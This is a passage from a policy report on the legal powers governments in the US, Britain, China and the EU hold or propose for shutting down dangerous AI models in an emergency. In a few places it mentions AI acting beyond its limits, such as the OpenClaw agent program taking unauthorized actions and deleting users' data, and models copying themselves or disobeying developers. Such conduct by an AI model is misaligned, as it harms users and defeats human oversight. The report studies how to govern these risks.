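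Lieu said in an August interview that he wanted the bill "across the finish line this year", according to CNBC's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already presented a competing plan in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on a federal framework.

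### What state legislatures can do

State legislatures have passed more AI safety law than Congress, but little of it is for emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states that require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. California came closest to an emergency tool with SB 1047, which would have made developers build in a way to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, is lighter and lets companies fill in many of the requirements themselves, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers. A column in The Progressive in April 2026 complained that companies in California must report an AI catastrophe within 15 days, but that no state body has the power to do anything about it. The column called for a shutdown law "on the shelf, ready to pass".

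A state could write one quickly. California's legislature can pass an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately, by a two-thirds vote of each house. The state's emergency law already lists cyberterrorism as a cause for a state of emergency, and it lets the governor commandeer private property in return for reasonable payment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California. The legislature can also end an emergency declared by the governor with a resolution the governor cannot veto. Congress lost this power over presidential emergencies in the 1980s.

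The limits are mostly geographical and federal. Many of the data centers are in other states, where a California order would be hard to enforce, and many legislatures meet for only part of the year. In a fast crisis, states might also want to use the clauses that 35 of them added to their constitutions during the Cold War to keep government running after an attack. California's covers a "war-caused or enemy-caused disaster". Courts have almost never interpreted these clauses, and a cyberattack by an AI system might not qualify if no country was behind it.

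Congress could take much of this power away. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the Obernolte-Trahan draft would let state attorneys general seek penalties, but the federal government could freeze any of their suits by filing its own. States that opted in could act as emergency co-enforcers.

### A checklist for "February 2020"

Someone also has to take a prepared bill to the right office on the right day. In a memo for an event in early 2026, a member of the AI policy community advises organizations to prepare for their "February 2020", the last weeks before a subject takes over politics, as Covid did that March. The memo's writer had asked colleagues what they would do then and heard little beyond flying to Washington and calling everyone they knew.

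The memo recommends that each organization choose the one to three AI crises it thinks most likely, write a runbook of specific tasks for each, and update it twice a year. Planners then work backwards from the runbook to what they need to do now. If it requires a call to a committee's senior staff on the first day, somebody has to get to know those staff beforehand. The memo bases this advice on past crises, in which it says the officials who did well had no time to think and used what they already knew, as Bernanke did with his research on the Great Depression.

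The author later published the memo, noting that some readers had found planning inspired by it very helpful in the smaller response to the Hugging Face attack. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is secondhand and the author doesn't say what those readers did differently or whether any official acted on the memo. The Kill Switch Act's quick appearance that month isn't conclusive either, since its sponsors were already drafting it.

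The memo notes a risk in its own advice, since an organization that declares the emergency too early loses credibility, and other groups lose some with it. It predicts that declaring too late will be more common, because fear of embarrassment will make people start their checklists late.

### How early drafts go wrong

Technical thresholds go out of date fastest. The Center for AI Policy's bill treated 10^24 operations as the start of medium concern. Mowshowitz already thought that too low in 2024, and by 2026 it would have covered many ordinary models. The Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold in dollars, so the number of operations needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, the same money buys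 twice as many, and a model that the law once covered can fall outside it. To correct for this, the act has Homeland Security update its definitions every year. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it, which could easily take longer than the window.

Companies can keep their drafts current more easily than anyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Sherman counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. If a crisis came tomorrow, the most readily available proposal might well be a developer's. State legislation suggests how that would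 turn out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills failed and that modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. Industry drafts have some value because companies know what a lab can actually switch off, but a company has no reason to propose a clause that would let officials stop its own training run. The 2008 rescue had a milder form of this problem, since Paulson had been chief executive of Goldman Sachs, one of the nine large banks that received the first money.

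The third danger is that Congress grants a power in a panic and cannot take it back. House leaders replaced the committee's version of the Patriot Act shortly before the vote, and few members had time to read the new text. Congress set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent. One of the few that stayed temporary was used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and it did not lapse until March 2020. In a panic over AI, Congress could also grant the wrong power. A wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a freely available model would probably lead to a ban on publishing model weights, which would not help if a lab were losing control of a model it had kept secret.

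Congress did better in 2008, partly because section 8 of the Treasury's draft was such an obvious overreach that members of both parties immediately attacked it. An omission is harder to notice. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry clause for its shutdown orders. Adding one now would take a sentence or two, ending each order after 30 or 60 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

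## Britain's emergency law and the proposed AI powers

Britain already has an emergency law, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, whose orders lapse after 30 days. It gives ministers far wider powers at home than the Defense Production Act gives a US president, and no government has used them in 22 years. The act would be of limited use in an AI crisis because its definition of an emergency fits a cyberattack much better than a warning. The companies that build the leading models are also mostly American or Chinese, so a British order might not reach anyone able to stop a model.

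### The tests in the 2004 act

According to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a short official guide, ministers decided that Britain needed a new law after a fuel crisis and severe floods in 2000 and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. Part 2 of the Act contains the emergency powers.

Part 2 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. An event counts as threatening human welfare only if it may cause death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to transport, communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can happen abroad.

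Ministers do not declare an emergency, as a US president does. They make emergency regulations, normally through an order that the monarch approves on their advice. If that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. Either way, the regulations must pass three tests:

1. An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need is urgent.
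3. Existing law would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

Whoever makes the regulations must also state that they are appropriate, proportionate to the emergency and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

Regulations that pass can do anything an act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property without compensation, although that would be risky in court because the convention protects property. A minister could order every cloud company in Britain to stop serving a model by midnight, or take a copy of its weights from a British server. The main limits are that regulations cannot impose conscription, ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months.

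Parliament's role is much stronger than that of Congress under the National Emergencies Act. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Both houses can also amend or cancel them. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can then make new ones, but Parliament must approve those too, so an emergency lasting six months would need at least six approvals. Judges can strike down the regulations for breaching human rights, which they cannot do to an act of Parliament.

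### Why ministers did not use it for Covid

Ministers did not use the 2004 act for Covid, although the pandemic looked like the kind of emergency it was for. They relied on a 1984 public health law for the lockdowns and on the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days in March 2020. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the Commons, told MPs that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 act. Mason says in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials still dispute why ministers did not use it. Convenience may have been one reason, since the 1984 law gave Parliament 28 days to approve urgent lockdown rules, while regulations under the 2004 act need approval within seven days and expire after 30.

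Rees-Mogg's explanation would make it harder to use Part 2 in an AI emergency, because companies and researchers have published warnings for years. His reading is doubtful, because none of the three tests requires ministers to be surprised. But a government lawyer who remembered 2020 would probably raise it, and no court has interpreted Part 2.

### Whether a warning would be enough

The act can apply before any harm has happened. A situation that "threatens" serious damage is enough if the emergency is at least about to occur, so whether a warning meets the test depends on what it is about.

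Suppose government testers find that a model on public sale can break into hospital software, and that criminals already know how to get around its safeguards. The danger would be immediate, and the 2004 act's list includes disruption to health services. Something similar happened on October 22, 2026, when governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A minister could plausibly have used the act that day, although many owners were already taking their own sites down.

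Suppose instead that a lab in California privately tells ministers that its unreleased model has made AI research ten times as fast, and that it expects transformative AI in six months. Neither mass unemployment nor a sudden shift in power toward another country is on the list. Ministers would have to argue that the model might cause deaths or blackouts and that this was "about to occur", which is hard to say of something six months away. The terrorism part of the definition would not help, because British law defines terrorism by a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and a lab's research program has none.

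The act would therefore probably be unavailable until near the end of the window, when ministers would have little time left to use it. Parliament could change that by adding loss of control over an AI system to the list of harms and letting ministers act on credible threats that are not yet close. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on an upcoming review of the act, which is the obvious opportunity to make both changes.

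### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals

The best-known British plan for AI emergencies came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, in September 2025. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank's report concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied on voluntary commitments that were "imperfect and fragile". Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials in a disaster might need to act within hours and find that the levers they pulled were "not really attached to anything".

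The report made 34 proposals for the government's promised AI bill. It followed Britain's approach to biological threats, in which officials try to anticipate, prevent, rehearse for and respond to dangers. Ministers would get emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict public access to a model. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would run regular exercises with the leading developers.

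The proposal on information would fill a gap in the 2004 act. Emergency regulations could force a company to hand over test results, but only after ministers had shown that an emergency was happening or about to happen, and they might need the test results to show this. A duty to report incidents would apply even when there was no emergency, so ministers could get information before they had to show this.

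Shaffer Shane acknowledged to TIME that preparing for emergencies meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". TIME presented this approach as a way for Britain to prepare without angering Washington, where many officials saw the European Union's rules on models as hostile to American companies. The trade-off is reasonable for a country that hosts few frontier developers. But a government that only prepares for the consequences gives up influence over whether a dangerous model exists at all, and some of the consequences may be too large to manage afterwards.

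### Parliament's shutdown clause

The promised AI bill had not appeared by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Parliamentarians who wanted emergency powers sooner tried to add them to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as power and water.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version in the Commons, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs supported it, from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, plus one independent. The Commons finished with the bill in June without adopting the proposal. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a longer version in the House of Lords, which the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)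 prints in full.

His clause would allow ministers to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that many people or essential services in Britain use. The trigger has three parts, and a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe all of them:

- something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer system;
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
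- the compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe harm to human life or serious damage to national security.

Some of the clause's most useful provisions concern the time before an emergency. Companies would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister, and practice regularly. They would also have to report on what went wrong before restarting. Anyone who broke these requirements could face two years in prison.

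The minister would have seven days to explain an order to Parliament and would have to try to arrange a debate. But unlike the 2004 act, the clause provides for no vote and no expiry date. Its trigger is narrower than the act's, because a compromise must already exist. It would not cover the California lab in the second example.

The drafting has problems too. The clause would create no power itself. It says only that future regulations "may" confer one, and the ministers who opposed it would have had to write those regulations. In the Lords version, a new subsection (6) on penalties pushed the later subsections down, but the cross-references stayed the same. Read literally, the company's right to a written explanation and a High Court hearing now applies to the list of penalties. Even in Sobel's version, that right covers only the steps officials take against a company they suspect of breaking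 the rules. The company would have to challenge the shutdown order itself through ordinary judicial review. Courts can often correct a numbering mistake, but in an emergency the lawyers on both sides would be arguing over it while the system was still running.

The government resisted the clause, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That is true of AI in general, but it is a weak answer to a proposal about particular systems. A better objection is that a large data center serves many customers, so closing it to stop one model could also cut off a bank or a hospital.

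### The government's own version

By early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider changes to the cyber bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. The government also planned to look at how companies could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected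 that the package contained no new powers, timetable or duties on developers.

Within two weeks, the government proposed a new clause for the cyber bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalize those that refused. Smith complained that a single Monday in late October was probably Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause. The government had introduced the bill on November 12, 2025, so Parliament had worked on it for more than 11 months and was days from finishing when the government proposed the broadest AI power.

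The bill also lets ministers give a company secret or partly secret directions on national security grounds. In February an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, asked whether Parliament would be able to examine even the redacted directions, and the minister said yes. A letter nine days later described laying copies before Parliament as the government's "default position" (Hansard, 2026), a phrase that leaves room for exceptions.

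### What a British order could reach

Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it is based in London but belongs to an American company. A British order could bind its researchers and offices, and might delay part of Google's work on its next model, but it could not reach weights stored abroad or a training run in Iowa.

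A government in this position has more control over organizations in its own country than over the developer. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes plans that would let ministers order British essential services to stop using technology from a company they judged a security risk. A hospital or power company would have to obey even if the developer ignored the British government. The government's October clause similarly treats a developer as a critical supplier when, for example, an energy company uses its model. That gives officials a legal claim on a foreign company, but the threat behind it is mostly the loss of British customers.

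Ministers could also try to cut off public access to a chatbot through emergency regulations that require internet providers to block it and cloud companies to stop hosting it in Britain. Most people would lose access within a day or so. Determined users could get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Anyone who had already downloaded a model with published weights could keep running it.

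Smith mainly objects that this kind of pressure drives developers away. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the US. Getting a dangerous model late might be an advantage in an emergency, but the security teams that defend British networks would also get it late, and would face attackers who already had it.

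Britain is also exposed to AI shutdowns ordered abroad. When the US Commerce Department forced Fable offline in June, British customers lost it too, and no British law could have brought it back. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the argument that a shutdown power does nothing about this reliance on foreign technology. In June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on that reliance, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

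Over a period of months, a British government could probably protect its hospitals and power stations from a particular model, but it could not slow the project building the next one. Its best source of influence over that project may be the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists and tests the strongest models before release. The government promised the institute another £120 million in October. The institute's findings could persuade the US government to use powers that Britain lacks, but only while companies keep giving its staff access.

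### The War Book

Britain once had a written procedure for a national crisis, and it worked. Before the First World War, officials under Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, compiled a War Book that listed what each department had to do as war approached and in what order. They drafted the telegrams and legal orders beforehand. The book also separated a precautionary stage from war itself, so that ministers could start preparing when they were warned of war.

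On July 29, 1914, six days before Britain declared war, the Cabinet started the precautionary stage, and warning telegrams went out that afternoon. On August 5, the day after the declaration, Parliament passed the Aliens Restriction Act in a single day. Officials had also prepared this act in advance, and it gave ministers power over foreigners in wartime. In 1919 Parliament extended it into peacetime for one year, then renewed it annually until 1971.

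In 1939, departments again used a War Book, which contained checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions for evacuation and rationing. Mason notes that Britain stopped maintaining one in 2004, the year Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act.

Parliament can still legislate as fast as it did in 1914. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, it held a special sitting and passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was about to close its blast furnaces. An AI emergency law could pass just as quickly if it were already drafted, but the administrative work would take longer. An AI chapter of a new War Book would need draft regulations under the 2004 act, the names of people at each cloud company who can cut off a model at night, and a list of which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on which models. No minister could assemble that list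 in a weekend, and switching off a model without it might do more damage than leaving the model running.

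## Emergency procedures in China and the European Union

China maintains written crisis procedures of the kind Britain stopped maintaining in 2004. A national plan sets out who takes charge of each kind of disaster, and provinces, cities and counties write their own plans under it. The national plan has mentioned AI since February 2025. The European Union has no such plan for AI, but under the AI Act of 2024 officials in Brussels can ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. In both places officials could act before a model had done any harm, which would be hard under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

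### Four phases and a place on a list

China passed its Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it after Covid, effective November 2024. The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) covers sudden natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that cause or may cause serious social harm. It divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. For a flood, this means building levees, watching river gauges, evacuating people, and rebuilding and holding an inquiry.

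China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, applied the same four phases to AI in voluntary guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort generative AI incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of what users ask and what models answer. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the 2024 draft graded incidents by their effect on business operations and data, the losses they caused, and the harm to society. A model that had become alarmingly capable but had not yet caused damage would not rank on that scale.

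The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the new national plan on February 25, 2025. It requires local governments and ministries to monitor "artificial intelligence security", along with earthquakes, epidemics, unusual financial movements and data security (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) interprets this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. The list is weak evidence of that, because it also includes plant pests. The plan's definition of an emergency names cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents but not AI incidents, so officials would have to classify an AI crisis under another heading. A Politburo session in April 2025, which the paper also cites, is better evidence of high-level concern. At that session,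 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

### Who commands

In China's gravest emergencies, the Party leadership and the State Council make the decisions and set up a national command drawn from the ministries, the military and the local authorities. A single body leads the response to each kind of incident. The Party's cyberspace office handles cyber, data and information security, the National Health Commission handles disease, and the police ministry handles public security. The cyberspace office would therefore lead the response if an AI model attacked the power grid, but the health commission would lead the response to a pathogen designed with the same model.

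In principle, the province where a major incident happens runs the response. An AI incident may be hard to assign to one province, since the developer might be in Hangzhou, the servers in Inner Mongolia and the victims across the country. When an incident crosses provincial borders, the affected provinces run the response jointly or the central government, their common superior, takes charge. Under the plan, officials should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous. An AI emergency would probably reach the national leadership within a day or two of being reported.

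Chinese officials can issue a warning, at one of four levels from blue to red, when an incident is about to happen or has merely become more likely. During a warning they can close businesses, stop work and production, and take other protective measures. The threshold for acting is lower than Britain's. The grading is the weak point, because the plan leaves the State Council, or a department it names, to define red and orange warnings, and the AI guidelines grade incidents that have already happened.

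If officials did act, they could choose from many measures. Any government from the county level up can requisition equipment and premises, which would include data centers, but must return them afterwards and pay fair compensation. Orders from an emergency command have the same legal force as orders from the government that created it. A company that causes a serious incident by ignoring a safety hazard can be fined up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), lose its licenses and be ordered to suspend business. The threat to its licenses matters far more to an AI company than the fine. The legislature's first draft had made 1 million yuan the minimum fine (Wei, 2024).

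If these measures fail, the law refers to a formal state of emergency, which the State Council or the legislature's standing committee can declare. China did not declare one for Covid, even when officials closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, with about eight hours' notice on January 23, 2020.

### Fast orders and slow warnings

The weeks before that lockdown show where the Chinese system is slow. On January 3, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. The government did not publicly confirm that the disease spread between people until January 20. The revised law and the national plan both forbid officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports. But the law also makes it an offense to spread false information about an emergency, and Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) reported that the revision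 increased government surveillance of media coverage. An engineer who suspected that a lab's model was dangerous could report it through official channels, but would have good reason to fear punishment if the suspicion proved wrong.

The 2007 law required measures to be proportionate. Under the revision, officials must also choose measures that do less harm to third parties and the environment, and adjust them promptly as conditions change. Wei (2024), in the *June 2024* issue of his newsletter on China's legislature, welcomes these additions but doubts that officials would follow the rules faithfully in a real emergency, given what they did during Covid.

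Chinese officials may not need the emergency law. On July 4, 2021, four days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed its shares in New York, China's cyberspace regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. The app did not return until January 2023. The regulator declared no emergency and relied on ordinary cybersecurity law. The Cairo Review calls such control "state steering" and lists its tools as model registration, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. With so many tools, Beijing has little need to seize a lab. It also has a reason to avoid a takeover, because the lab could fall behind if its best researchers left.

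Chinese regulators have already had one small test with AI. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model act on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, a state vulnerability database warned in February that the program could take unauthorized actions, and in March the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete users' emails and other important data. Central regulators then restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The response took weeks, even though anyone could see the risk by running the program. Regulators would have much less evidence about a model that a lab kept to itself.

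### Company safety policies as the missing stages

In a paper first circulated in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues argue that China's rules require assessments before release and reports of incidents, but do too little to reduce catastrophic risk while companies are still developing a model. They think company safety policies could supply part of both the prevention phase and the warning phase. In these policies, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results would cross a threshold, and which safeguards it would then add. For example, a developer might commit to test every model on whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen and, if it can, to tighten security around the weights and delay release until outside experts have checked the filters. Anthropic's policy, which includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, is of this type.

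The paper finds a close match with the first two phases. Writing the policy and preparing the safeguards is prevention, and running the tests at set intervals is monitoring, which the paper compares to an earthquake early warning network. In China, a company must already register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. The standard for that assessment covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The paper proposes adding a safety policy to the required documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. Regulators have already considered some of these risks, since an early draft of the standard, from February 2024, mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons.

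The proposal is sensible, and it seems cheap. But it would leave four gaps in an emergency.

The registration rules apply to services for the public, so a lab that used a powerful model only for its own research would not have to register it.

The comparison with earthquakes also breaks down because the state runs the seismic instruments, while companies would mostly run the AI tests. Zhang and colleagues concede that companies may underreport, and they cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025, and neither had five of the non-Chinese signatories.

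A third gap is that nobody has written down which test result should lead the cyberspace office to issue an orange warning, or who should call whom. The policy sets out what the company should do when a model crosses a threshold, but not how that threshold relates to the government's warnings. A table matching the two might be the most useful page in the scheme, and a few officials and engineers could draft it in a month.

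Finally, the paper gives little detail on the response phase. It recommends suspending public and internal access to a dangerous model and having data centers cut off a model that is copying itself, but it assigns few of these steps to a particular office. China's existing rules go a little further. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content or misuse must promptly stop generating it, fix the problem and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). That duty concerns what a model produces for its users and does not cover a model that disobeys its developer.

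### What Brussels can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

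The Commission now has four powers over these models:

- Under Article 91 it can require documents and information from the developer by a set deadline.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code.
- Under Article 93 it can request measures, from better safeguards to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
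- Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing any of the above.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the same obligations.

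The code would help in a crisis by requiring developers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. China's deadlines are shorter. Since November 2025, its cyberspace regulator has required network operators to report significant cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. More unusually, the code also has developers estimate when they expect to build a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached, which Zhang and colleagues point out lets authorities plan. If companies did this honestly, the EU would get a regular forecast of when transformative AI might be close. But the code's four main risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a model whose main effect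 was to speed up AI research does not fit neatly under any of them.

### How long a withdrawal would take

As of early October 2026, the Commission had not announced the withdrawal of any model. The public formal steps were preparatory, such as the code and the Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider. Any estimate of how quickly the Commission could act therefore has to be based on the steps in the law and what it has done under similar laws. All durations in this table except the ten working days are rough guesses.

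| Step | What the law requires | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Legal basis, purpose and a deadline | 2 to 4 weeks | 1 to 3 days |
| Evaluation | Consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states | 4 to 12 weeks | Up to a week, or none |
| Dialogue with the company | Optional | 2 to 4 weeks | None |
| Hearing | At least ten working days, unless the case is too urgent | 2 to 3 weeks | After the decision |
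| Decision | Written reasons | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 to 4 days |
| Total | | 11 to 25 weeks | 3 to 14 days |

The Commission would take a legal risk if it requested a model's withdrawal without first evaluating the model. The EU AI Act lets the Commission request new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, the harsher measure, it requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the act would let the Commission request withdrawal without an evaluation. A developer would argue that a drafting accident should not make the most severe measure the easiest to use, and EU judges might well agree, since they test every measure for proportionality.

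The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests that both columns are plausible. In April 2024 it asked TikTok for a risk assessment of a new app, TikTok Lite, that paid users to watch videos. Five days later it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards, and two days after that TikTok suspended them itself. The Commission made the company's promise binding in August, 105 days after opening the case. But that law explicitly lets the Commission impose interim measures, and the AI Act's rules on models have no equivalent. An ordinary case against X, the social network, took almost two years from the opening of proceedings to a fine.

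National regulators have moved even faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data without first hearing from the company, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy until late April. Officials who need to act quickly might find privacy law faster to use than the AI Act, as the US government found export law faster in June 2026.

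The Commission can request that a company withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, but it cannot switch the model off itself. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the top daily rate in the proposed US Kill Switch Act. A company that refused would more likely leave the European market than pay, which would also remove the model from that market.

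Training is mostly beyond the reach of the EU's AI Act, which exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. One recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, even if a company uses them only internally. But recitals are not binding on their own, and regulators cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. The most important developers, apart from France's Mistral, also work outside the EU. Brussels could get information about an American lab's next model, perhaps early enough to be useful, but it could not stop the lab from finishing the model.

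### The internal market emergency law

The EU has another law whose structure looks better suited to a window of months. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 29, 2026, was a response to the first weeks of Covid, when member states closed their borders to each other and stopped exports of masks. In normal times, the Commission and member states train, run stress tests and exchange early warnings. If a threat could grow into an emergency within six months, the Council, where the member governments sit, can activate a vigilance mode on a proposal from the Commission. If the emergency occurs, it can activate an emergency mode. Each mode lasts up to six months and can be extended.

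The six-month horizon is almost exactly what an AI warning system would need, but the rest of the law is poorly suited to AI. A crisis must be "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" and must disrupt supply chains or the movement of goods, services or people. A wave of AI cyberattacks that stopped ports and rail freight would qualify, but a lab's report that its new model had made research ten times as fast would not, at least until the economic effects appeared.

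The law's powers are also unsuited to an AI crisis because none of them would restrict a dangerous product. In vigilance mode, the Commission and member states can monitor supplies of critical goods and services. In emergency mode, the Commission can ask companies for information and ask them to prioritize orders for crisis goods. Companies may decline to prioritize these orders, so the power is much weaker than a rated order under the Defense Production Act. The law excludes semiconductors, which a separate EU law covers, and that law's crisis stage deals with chip shortages. The EU could borrow the law's design, with its mode for credible threats, vote by governments, and end date, but lawmakers would have to add a definition that covers AI and a power to make a developer pause.

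### Command and review

In China almost nobody outside the executive could stop an emergency order. Governments must file their emergency decisions with the standing committee of the people's congress at the same level, but the law does not require its approval. If emergency measures prevent a lawsuit from going ahead, the rules on suspending proceedings apply. A company can in principle sue over a particular order, but the national plan puts a Party office in charge of cyber incidents, and Chinese courts do not normally hear administrative suits against Party bodies. DiDi never sued, although it waited 18 months for its app to be restored.

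In the EU, a developer would have about two months to challenge a withdrawal at the General Court and could ask the court's president to suspend it in the meantime. Amazon won a suspension of one of its duties under the Digital Services Act in September 2023, less than three months after suing, but a higher judge reversed it the following March. A suspension would usually come too late to save a model's launch from an urgent withdrawal. A challenge would still force the Commission to defend its reasons before an independent court, and that prospect would probably make officials more careful.

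China and the EU differ much more in which developers they could reach than in how fast they could act. China could act within hours, and the EU within a week or two if it used every shortcut the law allows. But an order to stop would bind several of the world's leading labs in China and almost none in the EU, even though the EU has the clearer procedure.

It is unclear whether Beijing would want to stop a lab. The Cairo Review lists conditions under which it might tighten control, including a serious safety incident, a lab that resisted state guidance, and evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. In the last case, Beijing would likely use emergency command to pool chips and speed up the labs. If it believed transformative AI was months away, it might stop its own labs only if Washington stopped American ones, and neither country's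 domestic emergency laws can arrange a mutual halt.

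## Draft treaties and crisis channels between states

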